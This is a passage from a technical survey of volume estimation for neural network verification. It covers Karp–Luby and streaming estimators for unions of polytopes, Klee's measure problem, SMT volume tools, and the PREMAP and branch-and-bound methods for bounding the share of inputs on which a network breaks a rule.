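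Two other programs are designed for higher dimensions, around a hundred or more. Cousins and Vempala wrote a MATLAB version of Gaussian cooling that ends each phase once its recent ratio estimates stop changing much, instead of using the proven walk lengths. VolEsti, by Emiris and Fisikopoulos, uses the short walks described earlier and offers both nested balls and Gaussian cooling. Neither program can guarantee its stated error, because a walk stuck in one part of a polytope can also produce stable ratio estimates.

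For a piece of an image network with 784 inputs, the walk length determines whether the calculation is practical. Under the same assumptions as in the comparison above, Gaussian cooling needs about 115 million points for a standard error of 5%. With n² hit-and-run steps between points, which take 12 seconds per point as calculated earlier, estimating the volume of a single polytope would take more than 40 years on one core. With one step per point, as in PolyVest, it would take about 40 minutes, but the result would have no guarantee of accuracy.

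## Measuring a union of polytopes or boxes that overlap

Adding the violating volumes of a network's linear regions gives the right total if the forbidden outputs form a single polyhedron. Other problems produce overlapping polytopes.

Regions can overlap when a program checks several rules at once, because an input can break two of them. If two analyses each produce a list of boxes in which a network breaks a rule, boxes from one list will usually overlap boxes from the other. Overlap can also come from a formula in *disjunctive normal form*, which joins several conditions with "or", where each condition joins linear inequalities with "and". Each condition describes a polytope, and a point may satisfy more than one.

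Describing the violating inputs differently sometimes removes the overlap. For a classifier with ten labels, the nine wrong labels give up to nine overlapping polytopes in each linear region. If the program assigns each violating input to the wrong label with the highest score, there are still at most nine polytopes, each with eight more inequalities, and they normally overlap only where two labels tie. This method works because comparing two scores takes one linear inequality. It generally fails for unrelated rules, because the inputs that break the second rule but not the first may form a non-convex set.

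### Inclusion–exclusion

For two bodies, the volume of the union is the sum of their volumes minus the volume of the overlap. For three, we subtract the three pairwise overlaps and add back the part that all three share. In general, *inclusion–exclusion* has one term for every non-empty group of bodies, with a plus sign for groups of odd size and a minus sign for groups of even size. M bodies give 2ᴹ − 1 terms, which is about a million for 20 bodies and 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100.

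The terms can also be very large and mostly cancel. For 30 identical copies of a body with volume 1, the union has volume 1, but the groups of 15 bodies alone contribute about 155 million. If the volumes are random estimates with errors of 1%, the total is meaningless. Stopping the sum early gives valid bounds, but they can be very loose. In this example, the sum over single bodies gives an upper bound of 30, and subtracting the pairs gives a lower bound of −405.

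### The Karp–Luby estimator

In 1983, Richard Karp and Michael Luby introduced a sampling method that avoids these sums. It needs only the volume of each body, a way to draw uniform random points from each body, and a way to check whether a body contains a given point.

1. Compute the volumes of K₁, …, K_M and their sum S.
2. Pick a body Kᵢ at random, with probability proportional to its volume.
3. Draw a uniform random point x from Kᵢ.
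4. Accept the draw if none of K₁, …, Kᵢ₋₁ contains x, and reject it otherwise.
5. After many draws, multiply S by the fraction accepted.

If a point lies in three of the bodies, the program can draw it from any of them but accepts it only when it comes from the first of the three. Every part of the union therefore counts once, and the probability of acceptance is exactly V/S, where V is the volume of the union.

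Shaw, Sarkar and Meel (2025), in *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas*, use the example of two squares, K₁ = [20, 40]² and K₂ = [10, 30]². Each has area 400, so their areas sum to S = 800, and they overlap in [20, 30]², which has area 100. On average, half of the draws come from K₁, and the program accepts all of them. The other half come from K₂, and a quarter of those land in the overlap and are rejected. The point (25, 25) is accepted if it is drawn from K₁ but not if it is drawn from K₂. The program therefore accepts 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8 of the draws on average, and multiplying by S gives 800 × 7/8 = 700, the area of the union.

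In two dimensions, drawing points from the square [10, 40]² around both shapes would work nearly as well. In 20 dimensions, the union of the two cubes fills only 0.06% of the surrounding cube, and plain sampling would need about 665,000 points for a relative standard error of 5%. The Karp–Luby method would reject only about one draw in two million, so the sum of the two cubes' volumes is already almost exactly the volume of their union.

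The acceptance probability p can't fall below 1/M, because the union is at least as large as the largest body, which has at least 1/M of the total S. By the formula for relative error in plain sampling, (1 − p)/(pε²) draws give a relative standard error of ε. The number of draws needed is therefore at most (M − 1)/ε², or 39,600 for 100 bodies and ε = 5%.

A variant counts the number c of bodies that contain x and averages S/c over all draws, rejecting none. A point in c bodies is c times as likely to be drawn as a point in only one, and dividing by c corrects for this. In the example, a quarter of the draws land in the overlap and count 1/2, so the average of 1/c is 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 again. The variance of a single draw falls from 7/64 to 3/64, so the program needs fewer than half as many draws for the same error.

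This variant suits a network with several rules, because running the network once on x is enough to count the rules it breaks there. If each rule forbids one polyhedron of outputs, that count is c. The linear regions don't overlap, so c is at most the number of rules, even if there are thousands of violating polytopes. With nine rules, p is at least 1/9, and 3,200 draws give a standard error of at most 5%.

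### Fewer checks per draw

For general bodies, finding c requires checking x against every other body. Up to M/ε² draws may be needed, which takes at most about M²/ε² checks in total. Karp, Luby and Madras lowered this bound to the order of M/ε² in 1989. After drawing x, their algorithm picks bodies uniformly at random until it finds one that contains x, and records the number of picks T. If c of the M bodies contain x, T is M/c on average, so the algorithm can use ST/M in place of S/c.

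For the two squares, T is always 1 if x lies in the overlap and averages 2 elsewhere. The overall average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 7/4, so the area of the union is 800 × (7/4)/2 = 700.

Heavy overlap requires more draws, but each draw takes fewer checks. A draw takes MV/S checks on average, and about 2S/(Vε²) draws are enough for a relative standard error of ε. The total is therefore about 2M/ε² checks, which doesn't depend on the overlap. For 100 bodies and an error of 5%, that is about 80,000 checks.

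### One body at a time

These methods must keep every body available for later checks. A *streaming* algorithm processes each body once and then discards it, storing only a limited set of sample points. Meel, Vinodchandran and Chakraborty developed one for finite sets in 2021, and Shaw and colleagues adapted it to polytopes.

The program stores a set X of points and a density p, the expected number of points per unit of volume. It starts with X empty and p = 1, and handles each new body K as follows.

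1. Delete every stored point that lies in K.
2. Choose how many points to draw from K, using a Poisson distribution with mean p · vol K.
3. If the stored and new points together would exceed a fixed limit, halve p, delete each stored point with probability 1/2, choose a smaller number of new points to match, and repeat this step if necessary.
4. Draw the new points uniformly from K and add them to X.

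At the end, the estimate is the number of stored points divided by p.

Suppose the limit is 60 points and [20, 40]² arrives first. At p = 1 the program would have to store about 400 points, so it halves p three times, to 1/8, and stores about 50. When [10, 30]² arrives, the program deletes the quarter of the stored points that lie in the overlap, leaving about 37. Adding 50 more would exceed the limit, so it halves p to 1/16. On average it ends with 18.75 old points and 25 new ones, which gives an estimated area of 43.75 × 16 = 700.

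Step 1 ensures that each part of the union gets its points from the last body that contains it. The final number of points has a Poisson distribution with mean pV, so its relative standard error is 1/√(pV). About 44 points give an error of 15%, and 400 give 5%, regardless of the number of bodies. A high-probability guarantee requires a limit that also grows with log M. According to Bringmann and colleagues, streaming algorithms match the M/ε² total of Karp, Luby and Madras up to logarithmic factors.

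### Axis-parallel boxes

If every body is a box with sides parallel to the axes, finding the volume of the union is *Klee's measure problem*. Victor Klee posed it in 1977 for intervals on a line, where a program can solve it by sorting the endpoints and adding up the covered lengths.

In n dimensions, a simple exact method extends every side of every box into a full hyperplane. These hyperplanes cut the space into cells that each lie wholly inside or outside the union, but 1,000 boxes in five dimensions can produce 3.2 × 10¹⁶ cells. Timothy Chan's 2013 algorithm takes time of order M^(n/2) + M log M for M boxes and constant n. It works recursively, starting with one cell around all the boxes.

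1. If a box covers the whole cell, count the cell's full volume and stop.
2. Find the boxes that act as slabs, meaning that within the cell they are limited in only one coordinate. Add the volume they cover, cut that part out, and push the remaining parts of the cell together.
3. Cut the cell in two and repeat the procedure on both halves.

Without the slabs, every remaining box has a corner (in two dimensions) or an edge (in three) inside the cell. A suitable cut divides these corners or edges between two new cells, and over the rounds the amount of work in each cell shrinks by a factor of about 2^(2/n) per cut. After (n/2) log₂ M rounds, there are about M^(n/2) cells, each with almost no work left.

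Sampling takes less time in high dimensions. The method of Karp, Luby and Madras takes time of order Mn/ε², because each query on a box takes n operations. Bringmann and colleagues found an approximation algorithm whose time, for constant n, is of order

(M + 1/ε²) log^(2n+1) M.

The program groups boxes into classes whose side lengths agree to within a factor of two in every dimension. For each class, it lays a grid of cells of similar size over the boxes, draws random points in the cells that the boxes touch, and discards points outside the boxes. Since the cells and the boxes have similar shapes, a good fraction of the points fall inside the boxes. The program also discards points that lie in a box from a later class. This second test removes few points on average, because boxes of very different shapes share little of their volume and only a few other classes have boxes of similar shape.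 The program runs both tests quickly using a search structure built from the box corners.

The time is nearly linear in M, but the power of the logarithm matters. The table gives the three bounds for 1,000 boxes and ε = 0.01, using base-2 logarithms and omitting constant factors.

| Dimensions | Exact algorithm | Karp, Luby and Madras | Bringmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁷ | 10⁹ |
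| 5 | 3 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁷ | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁸ | 10²⁵ |

Even in two dimensions and for very small ε, the newer bound doesn't fall below that of Karp, Luby and Madras until there are around two million boxes. The running time may be much lower than the bound, but for boxes in the input space of a network, the two older methods look like the better choice.

### Why general bodies need M/ε² queries

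The faster algorithm reads the corners of the boxes. Bringmann and colleagues prove that an algorithm limited to volume, sampling and containment queries needs on the order of M/ε² queries in the worst case, so the method of Karp, Luby and Madras is optimal among such algorithms up to a constant factor.

The proof starts from a problem about two lists x and y, each with ℓ entries of +1 or −1. The task is to decide whether their inner product, x₁y₁ + … + x_ℓy_ℓ, is above √ℓ or below −√ℓ. Any algorithm that succeeds with probability at least 2/3 must read a fixed fraction of the entries.

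The list x defines a shape made of ℓ rectangles of area 1, where the j-th rectangle is in the upper row if xⱼ = +1 and in the lower row if xⱼ = −1. The list y defines a second shape in the same way. If the lists differ in k places, the union of the shapes has area ℓ + k and the inner product is ℓ − 2k. For example, if x = (+1, −1, +1) and y = (+1, +1, +1), the area is 4 and the inner product is 1. The area is at most 2ℓ, so an estimate of it within relative error ε gives k to within 2εℓ and the inner product to within 4εℓ. If ℓ = 1/(16ε²), the error in the inner product is at most √ℓ, which is small enough to decide between the two cases.

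A volume query reveals nothing, since both shapes always have area ℓ. A sampling or containment query reveals at most one entry. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² queries for two shapes.

To gain the factor M, the proof cuts every rectangle into M pieces and distributes them at random among M shapes, so a containment query usually tests a point in a piece that belongs to a shape other than the one queried. It also adds a large band shared by all the shapes, so most random points fall in the band and provide no information. Learning one entry then takes on the order of M queries of either kind.

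These shapes are polygons of equal area in the plane, so the obstacle doesn't come from high dimension. But the theorem doesn't cover a program that reads the inequalities that define its polytopes, and such a program might do better.

### The volume of a logical formula

*Satisfiability modulo theories*, or SMT, deals with formulas that combine inequalities using "and", "or" and "not". Ordinary SMT solvers decide whether a formula has a solution. VolCE splits the set of solutions into polytopes and measures how large the set is.

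As Zhang and colleagues describe it, VolCE avoids overlaps by listing the true/false assignments to the inequalities that satisfy the formula. Any two assignments differ on at least one inequality, so their polytopes don't overlap and their volumes can be added. To reduce the number of polytopes, the program tries reversing individual inequalities. If the formula holds either way, it drops that inequality and merges the assignments into one "bunch". In tests by Ge and colleagues, exact computation often failed to produce a result within an hour in eight or more dimensions, while estimation worked up to about 30 dimensions.

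Dividing the union into disjoint polytopes can produce many pieces. Removing a polytope with m inequalities from another leaves up to m pieces, where the i-th piece satisfies the first i − 1 inequalities and violates the i-th. Removing a second polytope can split each of these again. Shaw and colleagues report a case in which 7 overlapping polytopes became 20,595 disjoint ones.

Their program, ttc, keeps the overlapping polytopes. It converts the formula to disjunctive normal form, estimates the volume of each polytope with VolEsti, and combines the polytopes with the streaming algorithm, using hit-and-run to draw the points. (The proof replaces the continuous space with a fine grid, because the original streaming method needs finite sets.)

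Shaw and colleagues tested ttc on 1,131 artificial formulas, each a union of 6 to 42 intersecting polytopes in 6 to 34 dimensions. With one processor core and an hour per formula, ttc solved 1,112. The earlier tool, SharpSMT, solved 145 when it estimated volumes with PolyVest and 142 when it computed them exactly with VINCI. On the 142 formulas with an exact answer, ttc's median error was 5.9% and its largest was 39%, below the permitted 80%.

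ttc is much faster, but it was built for unions of intersecting polytopes. Shaw and colleagues left out the standard SMT-LIB benchmarks because these contain regions as thin as 10⁻⁷, which the older tools treat as having no volume. The accuracy figures cover only formulas that VINCI could solve, which are the easier ones. Converting a formula to disjunctive normal form can take exponential time, though here it never took more than 1.2 seconds.

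The implementation also lacks the guarantee that Shaw and colleagues prove for the algorithm. They use n steps of hit-and-run per point because the roughly 10¹⁰n² steps required by the theory are impractical. The proof also requires the density of the sampled points to be within a small percentage of uniform *everywhere*, but the hit-and-run theory they rely on guarantees only a small total variation distance.

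### A sunflower that samplers can miss

*Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* (Banerjee, Bal and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small total variation distance isn't enough to guarantee a small relative error. A distance of η can change the acceptance probability in the Karp–Luby method by η. That probability may be as small as 1/M, so the relative error can reach ηM. Sarkar, a developer of ttc, also co-wrote this paper.

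Their counterexample is a family of bodies called a *sunflower*. It is built from a regular simplex K in M − 1 dimensions, which has M facets. Each facet is the base of a shallow pyramid whose height is a fraction a of the height of K, so the pyramid's volume is a · vol K. Body Kᵢ consists of K and the i-th pyramid. It is convex because the tip of the pyramid lies just outside one facet and on the inner side of all the others. The bodies share the core K, and their pyramids, the petals, don't overlap. For M = 3, the sunflower is a triangle with a shallow triangular petal on each side.

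Now suppose the sampler for every body draws uniform points from the core only, and the volume estimate for every body is vol K. Each sampler's total variation distance from uniform is a/(1 + a), the share of the body that the petal fills. With a = 0.01 and 101 bodies in 100 dimensions, every sampler and every volume estimate is accurate to within 1%. But the 101 petals have a total volume of 1.01 vol K, so the true volume of the union is 2.01 vol K.

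In a second case, the bodies are 101 identical copies of K, whose union has volume vol K. The volume estimates and the distribution of the random points are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that relies on them can't distinguish the cases, however many points it draws. In at least one case, its estimate is therefore off by more than, say, 20% with probability at least 1/2. Checking which bodies contain the sampled points doesn't help, because every point of the core lies in all the bodies. An algorithm could detect the petals by testing other points, but neither the Karp–Luby method nor the streaming algorithm does this.

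A real random walk wouldn't avoid the petals completely, so Banerjee and colleagues also tested ttc itself. They ran it on 26 unions of axis-parallel boxes and 20 sunflowers, with a target error of 20% and 1,000n hit-and-run steps per point. They describe that number of steps as the setting in ttc's implementation, although the ttc paper gives n steps. The error tended to grow with thinner boxes and more petals, and exceeded 20% on some instances. They conclude that a walk length that doesn't depend on the shape of the bodies isn't always sufficient, but that hit-and-run behaves much better than the sampler in the proof.

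### A stricter requirement and its cost

One remedy is to require every sampler to reach a total variation distance of order ε/M, which is about 0.002 or less for 101 bodies and ε = 0.2. In theory this adds few steps, because the proven walk lengths grow only logarithmically as the required distance shrinks.

Banerjee and colleagues propose a condition that describes the risk more directly. A *tail-controlled* sampler may have any density on an exceptional part of the body, but elsewhere its density must be within a factor of 1 ± η of uniform. The exceptional part may fill at most a fraction β of the body and receive at most a fraction 2β of the points. If β = ε/(32M), the exceptional parts of all M bodies together fill at most ε/32 of the union, so missing them completely has little effect on the volume estimate. The sampler in the sunflower example fails this condition because each petal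 fills about 1% of its body, which is far more than this β.

Their algorithm, Alpona, is a version of the streaming method that works directly with continuous bodies. It returns an (ε, δ)-estimate if the samplers are tail-controlled with η = ε/32 and each body's volume is known to within a relative error of ε/32. It stores at most (576/ε²) ln(16M/δ) points, about 139,000 for 100 bodies with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. Meeting the volume requirement is also slow. Sampling time grows as 1/ε², so estimating a volume to within ε/32 takes about 1,000 times as long as estimating it to within ε.

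To draw the points, Banerjee and colleagues prove that hit-and-run is tail-controlled after a number of steps of order

n²(R/r)² (n log(R/d) + log(M/ε)),

where the body contains a ball of radius r and lies in one of radius R, and d is the distance from the starting point to the boundary. In an older bound, the factor n also multiplied log(M/ε). If R/r is bounded, the improvement lowers the order of Alpona's total running time only when log M grows faster than log⁴ n, because otherwise estimating the volumes of the bodies takes most of the time.

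Large constant factors make these walks impractical. The older bound has a factor of 10¹¹. For 100 cubes in five dimensions and ε = 0.2, it requires about 10¹⁵ steps per point, which would take about 20 years at 1.6 million steps per second. Banerjee and colleagues prove that Alpona is correct but report no running times, so it is not yet a replacement for ttc.

Networks with few inputs don't need such walks, because a program can cut the polytopes into simplices to get exact volumes and exactly uniform points. For boxes, computing the volume and sampling uniformly are easy in any dimension. With more inputs, it helps that each point lies in few violating polytopes. Banerjee and colleagues show that if no point lies in more than τ bodies, β = ε/(32τ) is enough. For a network with four rules that each forbid one polyhedron of outputs, τ is at most 4, ignoring shared boundaries, even if the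 rules produce 80,000 violating polytopes.

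## Bounding the violating volume without listing every region

An exact method has to find every violating polytope before it can return a total, and many networks have far too many linear regions for that. A program can instead compute a *bracket*, a lower and an upper bound on the violating share, and narrow it until it is tight enough or time runs out. The lower bound is the volume of a set that provably lies inside the violating set (an under-approximation), and the upper bound is the volume of a set that provably contains it (an over-approximation). Zhang and colleagues build both sets from polytopes in PREMAP, the tool used in the earlier parking example.

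### Linear bounds on the output

On a given region, only the unstable neurons make a network non-linear. If such a neuron's preactivation s lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

for every α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and the program is free to choose its slope α. Replacing a ReLU with these two lines is a form of *linear relaxation*. Unlike the approximate star method, it adds no new variables, so everything stays in terms of the inputs.

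To find a lower bound on an output, the program works backwards from the last layer. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. It then substitutes the affine formulas for the preactivations and repeats the procedure one layer earlier, until only the inputs remain. The result is an affine function that never exceeds the output in the region. Swapping the two lines gives an upper bound. Applying the same procedure to each neuron in turn gives the limits l and u. The procedure uses matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many regions at once. CROWN is a well-known version of this method.

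### One polytope inside and one outside

Suppose the network breaks the rule when g₁(x), …, g_K(x) are all at least 0. The program computes a linear lower bound on each gᵢ. The points of the region where all K bounds are at least 0 form a polytope, and the network breaks the rule at every point in it because each gᵢ is at least as large as its lower bound. Linear upper bounds give a second polytope, which contains every violating input in the region.

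In the two-input example, both preactivations range from −1 to 1 on the unit square, so each upper line is (s + 1)/2. The lower bound on the output y = h₁ − h₂ is

y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

Even with the best slope, α = 1, the right-hand side reaches 1/2 only at the corner (1, 1), so the inner polytope has no area. The upper bound is

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 − α(x₁ − x₂),

where α is now the slope for h₂. The line on which this bound equals 1/2 passes through the centre of the square for every α, so the outer polytope always fills half of the square. The first bracket is therefore [0, 1/2], while the true share is 3/32.

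A classifier's safe inputs are often easier to approximate than its violating ones, because "the correct label has the highest score" describes a single polyhedron of outputs. If polytopes inside the safe set fill a share q of the domain, the violating share is at most 1 − q. Zhang and colleagues point out that an over-approximation of the safe set can't prove that a network is right on at least 90% of its inputs. An over-approximation that fills less than 90% of the domain does disprove the claim.

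### Cutting the domain

One polytope is usually a poor approximation, so PREMAP refines it in a loop.

1. Start with the whole domain and its polytope.
2. In each region, draw random points and estimate the gap in volume between the polytope and the true preimage. Pick the region with the largest gap.
3. Cut that region in two, either halfway along one input or where an unstable neuron's preactivation is zero.
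4. Compute new linear bounds on both halves, and replace the old polytope with the two new ones.
5. Stop when the estimated total volume reaches a target, or after a fixed number of rounds. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The regions don't overlap, so neither do the polytopes inside them, and the volume of their union is the sum of their volumes. This union is a valid approximation whenever the user stops the program. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a cut never reduces the volume of an under-approximation, as long as the program doesn't re-optimise the slopes by random sampling.

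The table shows what one cut does in the two-input example, using the best slope in each case.

| Cut | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₂ = 1/2 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| x₁ = 1/2 | 1/40 | 7/40 |
| Neuron h₁ | 0 | 1/8 |
| Neuron h₂ | 3/32 | 1/3 |
| Both neurons | 3/32 | 3/32 |

Splitting on h₂ immediately makes the lower bound on the violating volume exact. With α = 1 for h₁, the lower bounds on y are x₁ + x₂ − 1 where h₂ is off and 2x₂ − 1 where it is on. These match the network's true formulas wherever h₁ is on, and no input breaks the rule where h₁ is off. The upper bound on the volume stays loose because the upper line for h₁ is still too high. The two outer polytopes have areas 1/4 and 1/12.

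Splitting on h₁ alone instead tightens only the upper bound on the violating share. The upper line for h₂ still keeps the lower bound on y at 1/2 or less, so the inner polytope remains a single point. But on the half where h₁ is on, y is at most x₁ + x₂ − 1, which limits the violations to a triangle of area 1/8. Both splits give valid bounds, so we can combine the lower bound from splitting on h₂ with the upper bound from splitting on h₁. This puts the violating share between 9.4% and 12.5% without splitting any region on both neurons. PREMAP computes under- and over-approximations in separate runs, so each run can use different splits.

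Halving the square at x₂ = 1/2 leaves both bounds looser than halving it at x₁ = 1/2. On the upper half, the preactivation of h₂ ranges only from −1 to 1/2, so its upper line drops to (s + 1)/3. The inner polytope becomes a right triangle with legs 1/4 and 1/8 and area 1/64.

### Choosing a cut

When PREMAP cuts along inputs, it tries every input and keeps the cut that scores best on a smoothed estimate of volume. When it cuts along neurons, it picks the one whose zero boundary divides the random points most evenly. That rule doesn't always find the most useful neuron. In the two-input example, both boundaries are diagonals of the square, so the neurons tie, but only cutting along h₂ improves the lower bound.

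Cutting along inputs generally works better when the network has few inputs, since one such cut can stabilise several neurons. For a four-input controller that balances a pole on a cart, PREMAP needed 3 polytopes with input cuts and 106 with neuron cuts to cover at least 75% of the preimage. Trying every input of a 784-pixel image can exceed a graphics processor's memory, so Zhang and colleagues use neuron cuts for images.

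In the first hidden layer, the boundary where a neuron's preactivation is zero is a hyperplane. In later layers it usually bends, so PREMAP replaces it with a flat boundary based on linear bounds on the preactivation. Zhang and colleagues note that any flat boundary between the lower and upper bounds keeps the polytopes disjoint. The under-approximation can still be unsound, because a point on the wrong side of the flat boundary falls in a polytope calculated for the neuron's other state, whose bounds may not hold at that point. Requiring the lower bound to be at least 0 on the active side and the upper bound to be at most 0 on the inactive side is safe, but it leaves out a strip in between.

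### Optimising the volume

The lower bound on the violating share depends heavily on the slopes. After the split on h₂, it is 9.4% with α = 1, 5.1% with α = 0.8 and zero with α = 0.5. A larger network has a slope for every unstable neuron, so PREMAP searches for good values by gradient descent.

A tiny change in a slope usually leaves the number of random points inside the polytope unchanged, so using this number as the objective would give a gradient of zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each point x a score σ(min gᵢ(x)), where gᵢ now stands for the linear bound and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The score is close to 1 deep inside the polytope and close to 0 far outside. They also replace the minimum with the smooth function −log Σ exp(−gᵢ(x)). A poor search result makes the polytope smaller than necessary but never unsound.

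The same kind of score guides the choice of input cuts. Early inner polytopes are often empty, in which case a plain volume estimate would give every cut the same score. The smooth score also rewards cuts that bring the bounds closer to being satisfied. For under-approximations on the tested controllers, it reduced the number of polytopes by 44% and the time by 51% on average.

The linear bounds should use the extra information from a neuron cut. On the side of the cut where the neuron's preactivation z is at most 0, βz is also at most 0 for any β ≥ 0, so adding it to a lower bound keeps the bound valid. On the other side, the program subtracts βz. PREMAP optimises β, a *Lagrange multiplier*, together with the slopes.

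In the two-input example, adding a term that is never positive doesn't help, because z is an exact affine function of the inputs and the term can only shrink the inner polytope. In a deeper network, z depends on earlier unstable neurons, so the term can cancel part of their coefficients in the bound and remove some of the error from their relaxation. On one image classifier, the multipliers raised the coverage from 16.5% to 75.1% and reduced the time from 507 to 366 seconds. For over-approximations, the best values of β were almost always close to zero and made little difference.

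### Proved polytopes, estimated volumes

PREMAP uses random points to choose where to cut and which slopes to use. If the linear bounds and boundaries are valid, every polytope is sound whichever points the program draws. But the program also estimates the volumes by counting points, and these estimates can be too high.

An earlier version of the method, in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023), deals with this by computing the exact volume once the estimate reaches the target. It returns "True" only if the exact volume also reaches the target. The algorithm printed in the later PREMAP paper leaves out this check, so its "True" is a statistical result, although the paper's proof of soundness still refers to the exact volume.

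The difference matters most near the target. For the cart-pole and lunar-lander controllers, PREMAP reports that the network chooses the intended action on at least 90% of the inputs, based on polytopes that fill an estimated 90.0% of the input region. With 10,000 random points, the standard error of that estimate would be 0.3 percentage points. The program also checks after every cut and stops the first time the estimate reaches 90%, which favours estimates that happen to be too high.

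An exact check is quick when there are few inputs. After input cuts, each cart-pole polytope is a four-dimensional box cut by one half-space, so the cut-cube formula gives its volume from 16 terms. Exact methods can also handle a lunar-lander polytope, which has eight dimensions and 19 inequalities.

An exact check is usually infeasible for an image with 784 free pixels. The user could estimate the polytopes' total volume with a confidence interval, but sampling the network directly gives the same kind of guarantee for the violating share, without any loss from the relaxation. Here, the polytopes are useful mainly for showing where the network is provably safe.

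### Results by number of inputs

The next table gives results for under-approximations. *Coverage* is the estimated share of the true preimage that the polytopes fill. The target was 90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the others. VCAS is a system for avoiding vertical collisions between aircraft, and the Dubins task is to steer one aircraft into formation with another. Each image task starts from a picture of a digit and allows either any change within a small patch or limited noise on every pixel.

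| Task | Free inputs | Hidden layers | Coverage | Polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 1 × 20 | 94.5% | 4 | 1.1 s |
| VCAS | 3 | 1 × 21 | 90.8% | 15 | 11 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 × 64 | 75.5% | 66 | 31 s |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 75.1% | 97 | 76 s |
| Dubins | 8 | 2 × 256 | 75.0% | 677 | 590 s |
| Digit, 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 16 | 6 × 100 | 42.7% | 678 | 514 s |
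| Digit, 7 × 7 patch in a corner | 49 | 6 × 100 | 86.1% | 7 | 6 s |
| Digit, 8 × 7 patch in a corner | 56 | 6 × 100 | 21.4% | 954 | 677 s |
| Digit, noise up to 0.07 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 75.6% | 40 | 29 s |
| Digit, noise up to 0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 75.1% | 563 | 366 s |

The difficulty of bounding the volume depends on more than the number of inputs. PREMAP reached its target in 29 seconds when 784 pixels could vary slightly, but failed to reach it when 16 pixels in the centre of the image could take any value. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the number of unstable neurons, which grows quickly when influential pixels can vary over their full range.

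Even if a classifier is right on almost every input in the domain, polytopes that cover 75% of the safe inputs only show that it is wrong on at most about 25% of the domain. The polytopes would have to cover more than 99% of the domain to certify a violating share below 1%. For the Dubins controller, the number of refinement rounds rises sharply as the coverage target approaches 100%.

A volume estimate can also miss a small failure. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, returned "unknown" after 267 seconds for a digit with noise of up to 0.04. PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that cover an estimated 100% of the region. Like a random sample with no failures, this estimate doesn't prove that the classifier is right on the whole region.

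### Exact and inverse methods

Zhang and colleagues compare PREMAP with an exact method by Matoba and Fleuret, which splits the domain into linear regions and lists the preimage in full. On the parking task, the exact method took 53 minutes on average and found 13 polytopes. On VCAS, it took 106 minutes and found 131. PREMAP was hundreds to thousands of times faster.

That comparison probably makes exact enumeration look slower than it needs to be. The parking network has 20 neurons in one layer and two inputs, so it has at most 211 linear regions. NNV listed about 170 stars per second in the ACAS Xu tests described earlier, and at that rate it would list the parking network's regions in little more than a second. For networks this small, an exact answer from a good enumerator seems preferable to a bracket. PREMAP is more useful for the larger controllers, which the exact method couldn't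 handle.

The other comparison is with *inverse bound propagation* (INVPROP), by Kotha and colleagues, which looks for all inputs that lead to a given output set and uses the restriction on the output to tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons. On the parking task, its over-approximation was 5.9% too large and took 0.8 seconds, compared with 8.1% and 1.1 seconds for PREMAP. But the time needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth.

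PREMAP was faster than INVPROP on the controllers. For the lunar lander, PREMAP covered 76% of the preimage with 12 polytopes in 8 seconds, while INVPROP needed 256 polytopes and 325 seconds. For the Dubins controller, PREMAP reached 76% in 13 seconds, while INVPROP had covered 44% after six minutes. For the cart-pole over-approximation, PREMAP took 6 seconds and INVPROP took 225, but PREMAP's result was 24% too large, compared with 12% for INVPROP.

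Zhang and colleagues ran all these tests themselves, so the times are only a rough guide. PREMAP needed 20 polytopes for the Dubins controller in the comparison with INVPROP, but at least 211 for the same controller and similar coverage in its separate tests, presumably because the input ranges or settings differed.

### Bounding probabilities with boxes

The branch-and-bound method from Boetius and colleagues uses only boxes. It starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of a violation and keeps a list of undecided boxes. In each round, it takes the most probable boxes from the list and uses CROWN to bound the output on each one. If every input in a box breaks the rule, the method adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If none does, it subtracts the probability from the upper bound. It splits each remaining box in two and returns the halves to the list.

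A simple formula gives the volume of a box, and its probability under many common distributions, so the method needs no volume estimates. If the domain is a polytope, the method encloses it in a box, then computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that an input lies in the polytope and on the probability that it lies there and breaks the rule. The second probability divided by the first is the violation rate within the polytope.

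The drawback is that a box counts only if it is entirely safe or entirely violating. In the two-input example, one cut at x₂ = 1/2 proves that the lower half is safe but leaves the upper half undecided. The bracket is then [0, 1/2], compared with [1/64, 1/4] for PREMAP's polytopes after the same cut. Boxes also fit slanted boundaries poorly. The undecided boxes form a layer along the boundary, and with n inputs, halving its thickness takes roughly 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes. That factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 128 for eight.

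Boetius and colleagues prove that the lower and upper bounds converge to the true probability, provided that the output equals the threshold with probability zero. A ReLU network can violate this condition because its output can be constant at the threshold over a whole region. The proof also requires the method to keep splitting along every input. The splitting rule that performed best in their tests doesn't guarantee this, but a version that regularly splits the longest side does, and it performed about as well.

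On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, the method answered a set of robustness questions about ACAS Xu in 21 seconds on average. An older tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes on more powerful hardware. In a harder fairness benchmark with one to eight inputs, the method solved seven of eight instances within an hour. These tasks only require deciding whether a probability or a ratio of probabilities passes a threshold, so the program can stop while its lower and upper bounds are still far apart. The implementation doesn't account for floating-point rounding, though a strict certificate would have to.

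### Boxes with a statistical guarantee

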